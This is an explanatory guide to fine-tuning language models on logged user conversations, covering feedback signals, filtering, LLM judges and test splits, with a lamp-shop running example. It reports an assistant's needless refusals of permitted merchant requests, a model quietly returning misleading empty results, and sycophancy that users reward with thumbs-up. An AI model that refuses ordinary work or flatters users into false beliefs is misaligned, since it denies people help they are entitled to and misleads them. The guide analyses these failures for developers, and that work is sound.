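# Fine-tuning language models on their own users' conversations, and training on model-generated text

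## What does it mean to train a model on its own users' conversations?

Many apps, including some shops' support chats and coding assistants, use a large language model to answer their users. A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. An app's developer can save users' exchanges with the model and later train the model further on these records, hoping that the next version will do the same kind of work better. Each record, called a logged interaction, contains a user's request, the model's answer and, if there is one, the user's next action or message.

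Users' conversations cost little to collect, and they match real use. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes the conversations a chatbot has after its release as usually abundant, task-specific and cheap, whereas conversations from hired writers are expensive and often differ from what the bot will meet. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, which makes a code editor, adds that developers can simulate a computer for the model to practise on far more easily than they can simulate the person using it. But logs also contain the model's own mistakes, which training can reinforce, and people's personal data. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that users can disclose anything to a chatbot, including health details, and that a chat tends to reveal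 more context than a form or a search query.

### One exchange, from request to training example

A hypothetical online lamp shop uses a language model as its support assistant, and one employee handles difficult cases. A customer writes that she bought a desk lamp three weeks ago, has opened the box and wants to return the lamp. The assistant politely replies that the shop accepts only unopened goods, and only within 14 days. She answers that her order confirmation gives her 30 days and doesn't mention the box. The employee keeps the assistant's greeting and closing line, replaces the middle with the correct rule and sends the new version. The shop's software saves the whole exchange, including both versions of the reply.

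| Part of the record | Who wrote it | Possible use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions to the assistant | The developer | Context |
| Question about the lamp | The customer | Context: the request to answer |
| Answer with the 14-day rule | The model | An answer to avoid |
| Objection | The customer | Implicit feedback: a sign that the answer failed |
| Answer with the 30-day rule | The employee, around the model's greeting and closing line | An answer to copy |

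Before training, the developer removes the customer's name and order number and decides what kind of training example to make from the record. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that a single edit can be used in three ways. The developer can train the model to copy the rewritten answer, can pair it with the original and mark it as the better of the two, or can measure how much text the employee had to change and train the model to reduce that amount.

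Luckily, somebody noticed the error in this exchange. If the customer had believed the assistant, the log would contain a question and a fluent answer but no complaint, and a poorly designed filter would accept the wrong rule as a good training example.

The phrase "training on users' conversations" also doesn't specify whose words the model learns to produce. The Vicuna Team (2023), a group of university researchers who built an early open chatbot, counted only errors on the chatbot's side of each conversation during training and used the user's side only as context. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) give a good reason for this in *BlenderBot 3*. A model can simply imitate the human when the two parties chat as equals, but people who treat a bot as an assistant do not want it to treat them as one. For example, a lamp shop's model that imitated customers would learn to ask for refunds. The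 text to imitate therefore comes from a model, unless a person has written or rewritten the answer.

### The basic kinds of training

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, set during a very long first training run. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Saving a conversation or pasting a returns policy into every request does not change them. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the broader term "post-training" for everything that comes after the first large run on mostly web text.

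Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to reproduce given answers to given requests. For each word of the answer to a customer's question, the training program compares the model's prediction with the actual word and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more likely. SFT doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so it would teach the 14-day rule just as well as the 30-day rule. A person, a test, a rule or another model must therefore first select the answers that are good enough to train on.

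LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that saves memory. The developer freezes the original weights, adds a small set of new ones and trains only those. If the training goes badly, removing the added weights restores the original model. LoRA only determines which weights are trained, so a developer can combine it with SFT, preference pairs or reinforcement learning.

A preference pair consists of two answers to the same request, one marked as better than the other. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual method, in which a language model writes both answers and a human annotator picks the better one. At the lamp shop, the employee instead produced the better answer by correcting the worse one. Training on the pair raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Unlike SFT, it uses information about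 what the model should have avoided.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces answers, each answer receives a score called the reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward may come from a test that the answer passes or fails, from the user's reaction, or from a reward model, a second model that has learned from human preferences to predict which answer people would choose. Answers are on-policy data if they come from the same version of the model that is being trained, so logged answers stop being on-policy once the developer updates the model. At Cursor, Jackson and colleagues turn users' reactions into rewards and release a new version of their coding model as often as every five hours, partly to keep the data on-policy. They write that older answers would make an already noisy process harder.

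Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The term refers only to the source of the answers, so the training procedure may be ordinary SFT. Typically a large, expensive model teaches a smaller one, but a model can also teach itself if the teaching copy has more information. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) show the model the user's next message, measure how the probability it assigns to each word of its earlier answer changes, and train it to shift its probabilities in that direction. Given the customer's objection, the model would assign "14 days" a much lower probability.

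### History, 2019 to 2023

Hancock and colleagues at Stanford and Facebook built a "self-feeding chatbot" in 2019. It made small talk with paid crowdworkers and estimated their satisfaction from their replies. When the conversation seemed to go well, the person's reply became a new example for the bot to imitate. When it seemed to go badly, the bot apologised, asked what it should have said, and later trained on predicting such corrections. The bot chose its lines from a stock of human replies, and was tested on picking the reply a person had actually given from 20 candidates. When it started with 20,000 examples of conversation between humans, adding data from its own conversations raised its accuracy from 30.3% to 39.7%. When it started with 131,000, the gain was only 1.6 points, from 44.7% to 46.3%.

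OpenAI took only requests from its users when it made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that most of these requests came from the Playground, a web page for trying out the company's models, where a recurring notice told customers that their data could be used for training. The team left out data from customers' finished products, filtered personal information from the training requests and kept at most 200 requests per user. A team of 40 contractors then wrote answers to about 13,000 requests for supervised fine-tuning and ranked the models' answers to 33,000 requests to train a reward model. The reward model then scored answers to 31,000 more requests during reinforcement learning.

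In 85% of comparisons, the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 model it was fine-tuned from. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, which gives more direct evidence about the value of real requests. On requests from actual customers, these two models beat a baseline in 27% and 30% of comparisons, while InstructGPT beat it in 73%. Much of that gap may come from the rankings and RL, which were used only for InstructGPT, but the two models also did slightly worse than a model trained only with SFT on the contractors' answers.

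In August 2022, Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States, so that it could collect their conversations and retrain the model on them. The site had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and a box that users could untick to keep a conversation out of the research data. Meta planned to train the model in large batches rather than update it live. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) reported in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* that they had gathered over 353,000 conversations, and that around 30% of participants had been toxic or had tried to trick the bot. The retrained model gave good responses 94.4% of the time, up from 85.3%. This gain did not come from raw logs alone, because crowdworkers had labelled a sample of the messages to guide the training.

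Vicuna, released in March 2023, is Meta's LLaMA model fine-tuned on conversations people had with a different product, ChatGPT. The Vicuna Team collected about 70,000 of these conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) later gave the number as 125,000 after cleaning. Training the larger version of Vicuna cost around $300. In an evaluation that the Vicuna Team called non-scientific, GPT-4 rated Vicuna's quality at more than 90% of ChatGPT's.

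In 2026, training on users' conversations is routine among large companies but less convenient for small ones. King and colleagues found in 2025 that six leading US developers all appear to train on users' chats by default. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) extended the practice in April to individual users of its coding assistant, Copilot, who do not opt out. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on January 6, 2027. Small developers can still use other providers or open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and fine-tune within the licence.

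### Whose text is in the log?

The risks of training on conversation logs depend on who wrote the text the model is to learn, though developers tend to call all of their logs "our data".

Suppose the lamp shop runs an open-weight model and trains it on that same model's answers. The main danger is that the training reinforces the model's errors. Hancock and colleagues tested this by adding about 33,000 of their bot's own lines as examples to copy, and accuracy fell from 30.3% to 19.3%. When they kept only the lines that seemed to have satisfied the user, accuracy was still only 22.7%. The test rewarded resemblance to human conversation and the model was tiny by today's standards, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about a modern assistant. The filter's failure is more worrying, because a small app often has no way to judge answers except by guessing whether the user was satisfied. Repeating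 this training over several rounds can also cause model collapse, a loss of quality and variety.

If the shop instead pays for access to another company's model, that model generates the answers in the shop's log, even if the shop thinks of the assistant as its own. Fine-tuning an open-weight model on those answers is distillation. A strong teacher can help a weak student a lot. GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answers to those of plain LLaMA on more than 90% of test questions. But the provider's contract may restrict such use. The Vicuna Team offered its demo for non-commercial use only, subject to OpenAI's terms for generated data and other conditions. The student can also pick up the teacher's errors, and perhaps traits that no reader would spot in the text.

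Text that users wrote or corrected adds knowledge that the model lacked, such as the 30-day rule. It also contains most of the personal data, and its quality varies. In the BlenderBot 3 conversations, crowdworkers rated 66% of the humans' messages as good, against 83% of the bot's. Some users mislead the model on purpose. Shuster and colleagues report a test in which ordinary training produced a 4% error rate with helpful users and 31% when half the users were trolls. A filter that used each user's whole record reduced the 31% to 12%. Even an honest correction may improve an answer only partly and leave it far from the best one, as Misra and colleagues observe.

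A single record can mix all of these. The lamp shop employee's corrected answer still contains the model's greeting and closing line. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained open-weight models on 14,000 real conversations in which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, and derived the training signal from the users' replies. A label such as "corrected by a human" may cover anything from a moved comma to a complete rewrite, so a developer who wants to know which risks a training set carries needs to know who or what wrote each part, when, and under what permission.

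## What does an app record, and what do users' reactions reveal?

Most apps reach their language model over the internet, and the developer has no record of a conversation unless the app saves it. A small team can use a logging library, which is code inside the app that copies each request and answer to a database. Or it can use a proxy, a server that passes requests on to the model and keeps a copy of the traffic. According to the developer guide from Helicone, which sells such a proxy, the developer replaces the model provider's web address with Helicone's, adds a key, and labels each request with the task, the user's ID and whether it came from the live product. Each answer comes back with its own ID, which the app should save so that the developer can match the answer to a rating that may arrive a minute later or a refund that may arrive three weeks later.

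### What belongs in the record

A training record needs the model's answer and the full prompt as the app sent it, including the instructions, earlier messages and any inserted documents. Suppose the lamp shop's app adds the current 30-day returns policy to the standing instructions before every request. If the log holds only the customer's question and the model's answer, training will teach the model to state the 30-day rule from memory, and the model may keep doing so after the shop changes the policy.

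Tool calls matter for a similar reason. An assistant that looks up an order in the shop's database can truthfully write that the parcel left on Tuesday. If the training example omits the lookup and its result, it shows the model making up a shipping date.

The exact model version shows which model wrote the answer, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, help the developer reproduce it. A session ID keeps the messages of one conversation together and in order, so the developer can match each answer with the user's reaction. The record should also have a field for a later outcome, such as a sale, a return or a second complaint about the same order. The software engineer Pan points out in *Data Flywheels for LLM Applications* that a team can't recover data it never logged.

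To train a model, the developer exports the records to a file, usually in JSONL format, with one example per line. Helicone's sample code fetches up to 10,000 successful live requests from the past three months. It keeps those with a thumbs-up or an automatic accuracy score of at least 90, drops any that took more than five seconds to answer, and writes out the instructions, the request and the model's answer for each one. Helicone recommends at least 500 good examples of the task.

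This code would miss the lamp shop's best material, the reply its employee corrected. It exports the model's original answer, because the employee made the correction in the shop's own software after the answer had passed through the proxy. The shop has to save the corrected reply itself and replace the original with it in the file.

### Ratings and actions

Explicit feedback is a judgment the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up or a star rating. Implicit feedback is a judgment the developer infers from what the user does or writes next. Nearly every signal has a usual interpretation and at least one other plausible one.

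| Signal | Usual reading | Another possible reading |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | The answer was good | The answer was pleasant but wrong |
| Thumbs-down | The answer was bad | The user dislikes the shop's policy |
| Copying the answer | Good enough to use | The user wants to show somebody the mistake |
| Editing the answer | Close, but incomplete | The user has a personal taste in wording |
| Asking for a new version | Dissatisfaction | Curiosity about alternatives |
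| Rephrasing the request | The answer missed the point | The first request was unclear |
| Thanks | The answer helped | Politeness before giving up |
| Leaving | Nothing more to ask | The user gave up |
| Buying the product | The advice worked | The customer would have bought it anyway |
| Returning the product | The advice was wrong | The lamp arrived broken |

To train on users' actions, the developer needs a rule that turns them into labels. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a simple one. The RLinf team, which makes software for reinforcement learning, wanted to reproduce how Cursor trains its code completion on users' reactions. It modified Continue, an open-source plugin that suggests code as a programmer types. The plugin reports a suggestion as accepted if the programmer presses Tab to insert it, and as rejected if the programmer makes another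 edit or ten seconds pass without a Tab. These reports can serve directly as the reward, so the developer doesn't need to train a separate reward model.

Every suggestion gets a label this way without extra work from the programmer, but some of the labels will be wrong. The app records a rejection when a programmer ignores a good suggestion to answer the phone. It also records an acceptance when a programmer presses Tab on a bad suggestion and deletes the code a minute later. Checking later whether the inserted code is still there would catch the false acceptance.

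We don't yet know how well a model learns from these labels, because the RLinf team didn't have enough real users to test this. Instead, the team trained a small model on 3,000 Python examples, using scores from another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, in place of programmers' reactions. The average score on 1,000 test examples rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10. This is evidence that the training software works, but the experiment didn't test whether Tab presses are a good reward.

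The signals worth using also depend on the product. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes the training of a chatbot meant to be engaging. Its developers trained models to predict various reactions, including ratings, emoji and requests for a new answer. They selected training data using only two predictions, whether the user would continue the conversation and whether the user would give a thumbs-up, because the others were less reliable. Continued conversation may be a worse signal in customer support, where a customer who keeps writing may have an unsolved problem.

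### How rarely users rate answers

Articles for developers often say, usually without a source, that users rate fewer than 1% of answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) measured the rate in logs from Cider Chat, an internal Google coding assistant. The sample was 372 programmers, chosen at random from those who had used the assistant more than ten times in nine weeks. They exchanged about 36,000 turns with it in about 6,300 conversations. They clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on around 200 turns (0.6%) and in 2% of the conversations.

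Other products show the same pattern. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026), a study of the Asta research assistant, found that users rated fewer than 2% of reports, while users of one of its tools clicked a link in at least 15%. People who clicked links were more likely to come back than people who gave a thumbs-up. *UXBench* (2026) found that likes and dislikes were extremely rare compared with actions in a random sample of 400,000 turns, but added that actions are easy to misread. Someone who shares an answer may be pleased with it or about to complain about it.

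Rare ratings do more harm because satisfied and dissatisfied users are not equally likely to give them. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers, 80% of them good, and that good answers satisfy users and bad ones don't. If satisfied users rate 0.5% of the time and dissatisfied users 3%, the 8,000 good answers receive 40 thumbs-up and the 2,000 bad ones receive 60 thumbs-down. The apparent success rate is then 40%, half the true figure.

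In general, if q is the share of good answers, a the rate at which satisfied users rate and b the rate at which dissatisfied users rate, then

apparent success rate = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b).

The apparent rate can still show a trend as long as a and b stay the same. If the share of good answers rises to 90%, the ratings become 45 up and 30 down, or 60% positive. But if the developer makes the thumbs-up button more attractive and satisfied users start to rate 1% of the time, the original assistant gets 80 up and 60 down. Its answers are no better, but its apparent success rate rises from 40% to 57%.

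The ratings alone don't reveal a and b. Having an employee check a random sample of answers, rated or not, is safer. With 200 answers, the employee's estimate would usually fall within about six percentage points of the true rate. Ratings are also a slow source of training data. At the rates in this example, the assistant would have to give 125,000 answers to collect the 500 good examples that Helicone recommends.

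Asking every user for a rating removes much of the self-selection, but users then tend to rate generously. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), people chatted with a model, rated it and answered an automated interviewer's questions about it. Their ratings were much more lenient than their interview answers, and the two correlated only weakly.

### Feedback inside the conversation

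Users who don't rate an answer may still react to it in their next message. Nam and colleagues had a language model label the sentiment of every message that followed an answer. It found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of all turns (about 7% negative and 1% positive), over 13 times as many turns as had a rating. On a sample that two people had labelled by hand, the model's label was right for 85% of the negative messages and 69% of the positive ones. Pasted error messages caused false alarms because they sound negative whatever the programmer feels, so the team had to separate them from the programmer's own words.

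Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for more than mood. One of them read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 models, and kept the 223 that were in English and inoffensive. In 77 of these, the user had given feedback, 101 times in all:

| Type of feedback | Cases |
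|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | 37 |
| Asks for something the answer should have contained | 24 |
| Points out an error and says how to fix it | 18 |
| Points out an error without a correction | 13 |
| Praises, thanks or confirms | 9 |

Complaints outnumber praise because a correction may get the user a better answer, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues note, while thanks bring nothing.

They then used an open-weight model, Mixtral, to search for feedback automatically. It flagged 134 passages in the hand-labelled chats, but only 58 were correct, and it missed over 40% of the real cases. It extracted about 174,000 examples from the whole collection, with roughly 15 negative examples for each positive one.

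After training on about 8,400 answers that users had seemed to like, a 7-billion-parameter model beat the starting model in 78% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. The same model trained on an equal number of randomly chosen chats won 75%. Nearly all of the gain came from training on any decent chat answers, since the starting model had never been trained as an assistant. Choosing answers that users seemed to like added about three percentage points.

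*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used users' complaints from WildChat, a collection of conversations between ChatGPT and people who received free access in exchange for their logs. GPT-4 checked each message for nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction. Of 148,715 multi-turn conversations, 12.8% contained at least one of these signs, with 13,582 showing dissatisfaction and 5,447 showing satisfaction.

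The team then built 20,281 preference pairs. In the main version, the worse answer is the one the user complained about. GPT-4 summarised what the user wanted and used that summary to write a better answer. After training on these pairs, the small model Phi 3 won 32.4% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult technical requests, up from 15.4%.

Shi and colleagues also trained Phi 3 on GPT-4's answers to ordinary requests that involved no user feedback. That version reached 30.5%, so most of the improvement came from using GPT-4 as a teacher. When they trained another model, Qwen 2, the version without user feedback scored slightly higher on two of the three public tests. Training on users' complaints worked better when Qwen 2 wrote both answers in each pair and GPT-4 only filtered out the pairs that didn't fit the user's wishes. This version scored 36.1% on Arena-Hard, against 29.2%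 for the corresponding version without user feedback.

### Is this feedback too noisy to train on?

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) are more sceptical in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and found feedback in more than half of the later ones. In 30 of the 34 conversations they drew at random from WildChat, the user's second message contained feedback. Shi and colleagues had found feedback signals in only 12.8% of conversations from the same collection. The results differ largely because Liu and colleagues also count a request such as adding a label to a chart as a sign that the first answer fell short.

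Users' praise was a doubtful sign that a response was good. Requests that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average, and some users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints make good training data. They fine-tuned two older open-weight models, Vicuna and Mistral, on new answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote to 20,000 logged requests. In one version, the requests were random and GPT-4o-mini saw only the request. In another, the users had complained, and GPT-4o-mini also saw the old answer and the complaint. With requests from WildChat, Vicuna scored 6.86 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, when complaints were used, instead of 6.19 without them. On WildBench, whose tasks are longer and more detailed, using complaints lowered Vicuna's score from 28.7 to 23.4 and Mistral's from 56.2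 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, replied that the problem is how researchers measure the benefit of user feedback. They planted errors in good answers, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it would delete every user instead of only inactive users. Then they asked models to improve the answers with and without a user's complaint. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors without the complaint and 95.6% with it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 42.7% without it and 77.9% with it. With complaints from real conversations, the rates rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen.

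A stronger model then compared the two improved versions without seeing the complaint. In the real conversations where only the version written with the complaint solved the problem, this judge preferred that version 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. A developer who uses such a judge to filter training data could throw out the corrections that users supplied.

But the reply tests the repair of single answers, whereas Liu and colleagues measured what a model had learned after training, so it doesn't refute their findings. Its figures for real conversations are also less reliable than those for planted errors, because the automatic check on whether a problem was solved agreed only weakly with human annotators on the real conversations. The experiment does support using a complaint to repair the answer it refers to, and then checking the repair against the complaint.

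Even a useful complaint may apply only to the user who made it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. A model that learned to make every pasta dish vegan would annoy other users. When they used a model to classify real feedback, it labeled only 47.9% as feedback that should apply to all future users with the same question.

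One message can also contain several kinds of feedback. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a message that corrects a fact, limits the length, asks for a kitchen analogy and requests an unrelated poem. The correction and the limit apply to any valid answer to the original request, the analogy suits some occasions, and the poem has no bearing on the original answer. A single good or bad label for the whole message would lose these differences.

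### What users don't report

Studies of chat logs can count only what people wrote. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, asked 16 users what they do when an assistant disappoints them. Most said they repeat or rephrase the request, and many start a new chat or try another model. Several accept an answer that is close enough and fix it by hand, which looks just like success in the log. One said they check answers by "gut check", and another admitted to pasting text without thinking when short of time. Four of the five inexperienced users didn't know they could give feedback at all. The sample is small, but it suggests a log over-represents people who know the tool and care enough to dispute its answers.

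People also can't report errors that they don't notice. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined over 500,000 rated conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs because of Claude gave a thumbs-up more often than average. Users who showed signs of regret after acting on its advice or adopting its value judgments gave one less often. These are correlations among people who chose to rate, but they fit with OpenAI's withdrawal in 2025 of an overly flattering update to GPT-4o.

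Politeness also hides failures. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which studies when a small model improves by learning from users' feedback and when it gets worse, recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, and adding verified outcomes where they exist. For example, the lack of a purchase can reveal that a polite customer gave up. Outcomes can also expose errors that nobody could see during the chat, though only after a delay. If the lamp shop's assistant recommends a bulb with the wrong fitting, the customer will probably thank it, and the shop will find out two weeks later when the bulb comes back. The shop can then correct the label on that answer if it saved the ID.

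## How are raw logs turned into a training set with known origins?

A raw log mixes good answers with failed requests, repeated questions, automated traffic and personal data. The developer has to choose records, remove duplicates, discard or repair bad answers, and set some records aside for testing. As long as the original log may be kept, each step should save a new copy of the records instead of overwriting the old one, so that the developer can undo a mistake.

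### Sampling, duplicates and filters

Complaints are the easiest records to find, but they include only the failures that somebody noticed. Shopify, which makes software for online shops and fine-tunes models on its own logs, advises developers to also include randomly sampled traffic. Random samples can show what goes right or wrong in cases the team wouldn't have thought to pick by hand.

A random sample also reproduces the log's distortions. WildChat-4.8M, the largest public release of the WildChat conversations, has large spikes in traffic late in the period it covers. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use changes over time, attributes the spikes to large numbers of requests built from identical templates, for jobs such as translation, and excludes all conversations from September 2024 onwards. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies a less drastic rule to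 WildChat, keeping at most five requests from each group whose first 100 characters match. In a lamp shop's log, that rule would remove most of the requests from a wholesaler's script that checks stock every hour. But it could also discard real questions if the shop's website starts every message with the same long form.

Ordinary users repeat each other too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined 197,217 single-turn conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. Removing exact and near copies eliminated an average of 20% of the requests, and 26.5% in the worst month. To find near copies, the researchers turned each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looked for pairs with a similarity above 0.95, where 1 means identical. This method can mistake different requests for copies when a single word changes the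 answer. "Can I return an opened lamp?" and "Can I return an unopened lamp?" may have very similar embeddings, so the developer should compare the answers before deleting either record.

Simple rules can then remove requests that crashed, answers that broke off halfway and records missing the documents the model saw. Wrong answers are harder to find. A common shortcut is to keep only answers that passed some check, such as getting a thumbs-up or producing a database query that ran without an error. At Shopify, this kind of filter removed every example of a correct refusal.

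### Shopify's missing refusals

Shopify's assistant for merchants, Sidekick, can build customer segments, which are lists of customers for a marketing campaign or an analysis. The merchant describes the group in plain English, and a fine-tuned open-weight model translates the description into Shopify's query language. Shopify trained this model on tens of thousands of real queries with identifying details removed. All had passed an evaluation, and none was a refusal.

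The model therefore never learned to decline a request. When a merchant asked for customers who are doctors, it wrote a query, although Shopify doesn't store people's occupations. The query ran and returned no customers, so the merchant would conclude that none were doctors. Shopify's training metrics didn't reveal the problem.

To fill the gap, Shopify worked with Toloka, a data-labelling company, whose annotators produced about 600 standard queries and 602 refusals. Shopify added these to the old data and trained on the mixture, but the improvement was limited. Similar and sometimes identical requests appeared in both sources with opposite labels, a query in the old data and a refusal in the new.

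Shopify then used four leading language models as judges. It gave each judge examples from Toloka's set with the correct labels, and then ran all four on the whole training set. The judges could place a problematic request in one of four categories:

- Sidekick must first fetch more information.
- Shopify's segments lack the necessary feature.
- The request belongs to another part of Sidekick, such as analytics.
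- The merchant must clarify the request.

The categories must not overlap, or two judges who understand a request the same way could label it differently. Shopify changed a label only when all four judges gave the same verdict for consistent reasons, and dropped the requests they disagreed on.

Requiring all four judges to agree produces clean labels but discards data. Suppose each judge is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. All four are then right on 66% of requests and all four wrong on 0.01%, so the rule discards about a third of the data. Real judges share many mistakes because they learned from similar text and, in this case, from the same examples, so more errors will get through than under independence. The discarded requests also tend to be the difficult ones, so the training set will contain few of them unless people label them by hand.

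The new model scored 0.798 on Shopify's segmentation test, against 0.619 for the model in production, a relative gain of 28.9%. Shopify warns that this comparison overstates the benefit of curation, because the production model had never seen a refusal and any refusal examples would have helped it. A model trained on the plain mixture scored 0.762, so careful curation added only 0.036, about a fifth of the total gain. Shopify doesn't give the size of the test, and if it had only 500 requests, even that difference could be due to chance.

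In a manual check, Shopify found a refusal accuracy of 86.3% and a false refusal rate of 4.6%. Even a low false refusal rate can produce many needless refusals when most requests are possible. If 50 of every 1,000 requests were impossible, and the model refused 86.3% of those and 4.6% of the other 950, it would make about 43 correct refusals and 44 needless ones. Toloka names needless refusals as one of two main causes of Sidekick's poor answers in segmentation and analytics. In one case, the assistant had just shown a merchant's transactions by both location and payment type, but then would not continue unless the merchant picked only one.

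### Measuring agreement between judges

Shopify compared its judges with the human labels using Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

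Suppose two judges agree on 90% of requests. If each refuses half of them, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.8. If each refuses 10%, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, and kappa is 0.44. When refusals are rare, two judges who approve nearly everything without reading it will also agree most of the time.

Shopify's four judges matched nearly 90% of the human labels, with kappas above 0.75. These figures are consistent with a test set that, like Toloka's, has about as many refusals as standard queries. On live traffic, where impossible requests are probably rarer, the same accuracy would give a lower kappa.

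People don't agree perfectly either. Shopify recommends that two product experts separately label 25 random conversations before anyone builds an automatic judge. A kappa of about 0.2 means the instructions are too vague and need rewriting. Once the instructions are clear, the experts' agreement is the most a developer can expect from the judge. Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems* reports that changes to the judges' instructions raised the judges' kappa from 0.02 to 0.61, compared with 0.69 between people. A sample of 25 can expose bad instructions, but it's too small to show which of two decent versions is better, because a kappa of 0.6 would have a margin of error of roughly 0.3.

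The people who check a judge shouldn't see its verdicts first, since a plausible verdict is easy to accept. Toloka's annotators worked blind, and the segmentation judge's accuracy rose from 75% to 89% within a month as its instructions improved. Even high agreement doesn't prove that a label is correct. For example, two careful judges will agree on the wrong answer if the lamp shop's written instructions contain the old 14-day rule.

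### Repairing weak answers and balancing the set

A failed answer can become a good training example if somebody corrects it. Shopify has automated much of this work. Several models criticise the failed answer, another model combines their criticisms into one instruction, and the assistant handles the request again with that instruction added. If the judge approves the new attempt, it goes into the training set. If not, Toloka's annotators correct it by hand.

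As with database lookups, the record must include the information used to correct an answer. If the lamp shop's employee phones the warehouse before promising a customer a refund, the developer should either add the result of the call to the record or leave the record out of the training set.

The developer can then adjust the mix of request types. If 70% of the shop's requests concern delivery and 2% concern electrical safety, the shop could keep all of the safety examples and only some of the delivery ones. The developer should be more careful with refusals, because if they make up half of the training examples, the model may learn to refuse whenever a request looks unusual. The test set should keep the proportions of real traffic, or the developer should at least weight the results by those proportions, because needless refusals do the most damage among the many ordinary requests.

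### Keeping copies out of the test

The developer should set the test records aside before anyone repairs answers or tunes a judge. Picking them at random isn't enough. If a random tenth of the log goes into the test, a test request with one near copy elsewhere in the log has a 90% chance that the copy is in the training set. With two near copies, the chance that at least one is in the training set rises to 99%. The model could then pass by repeating an answer from training, and the score would be a poor measure of how it handles new requests.

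Many near copies come from a single user rephrasing a question or returning with the same problem. All of a user's conversations should therefore go into either the training set or the test set. A small app could permanently assign a random tenth of its customers to the test group.

This requires a user ID. WildChat identifies users by a hashed IP address, a code computed from the address of their internet connection. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* treats its results about individual WildChat users with caution, because the code only suggests which conversations came from the same person. Everyone in an office, for example, may share one address. The code also doesn't fully protect users' privacy. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a search tool for chat logs, describes how clicking on a code shows all of that user's conversations. One such user appeared to work for an immigration service and had disclosed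 clients' sensitive information. A shop's own random customer number is more accurate, but the shop should store the key that links it to a name separately.

The test data should also come from a later period than the training data, because requests change. On Chatbot Arena, the share of requests in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. The lamp shop could train on its records through September and test on October requests from customers in the test group.

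Some copies will remain even then. In the Chatbot Arena data, 7.3% of December's requests appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting close matches. These repeats are part of real traffic, so removing them all would make the test unrealistic. The developer can report one score for all test requests and another for those with no close match in the training data.

A test drawn from the app's own traffic is also a poor measure of the model's other abilities. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes training three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training data coming from Chatbot Arena. On difficult requests from the same website, their win rates against another model were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The lamp shop may care only about its own customers' questions, but a separate test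 would show what other abilities the model has lost.

### What a provenance record contains

Provenance is the recorded origin of a training example. The developer should save it with the conversation and update it at every step, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it later from the text.

| Field | Example from the lamp shop | What it later allows |
|---|---|---|
| Record and parent | Example 512, made from conversation 2044 | Tracing an example back to the original exchange |
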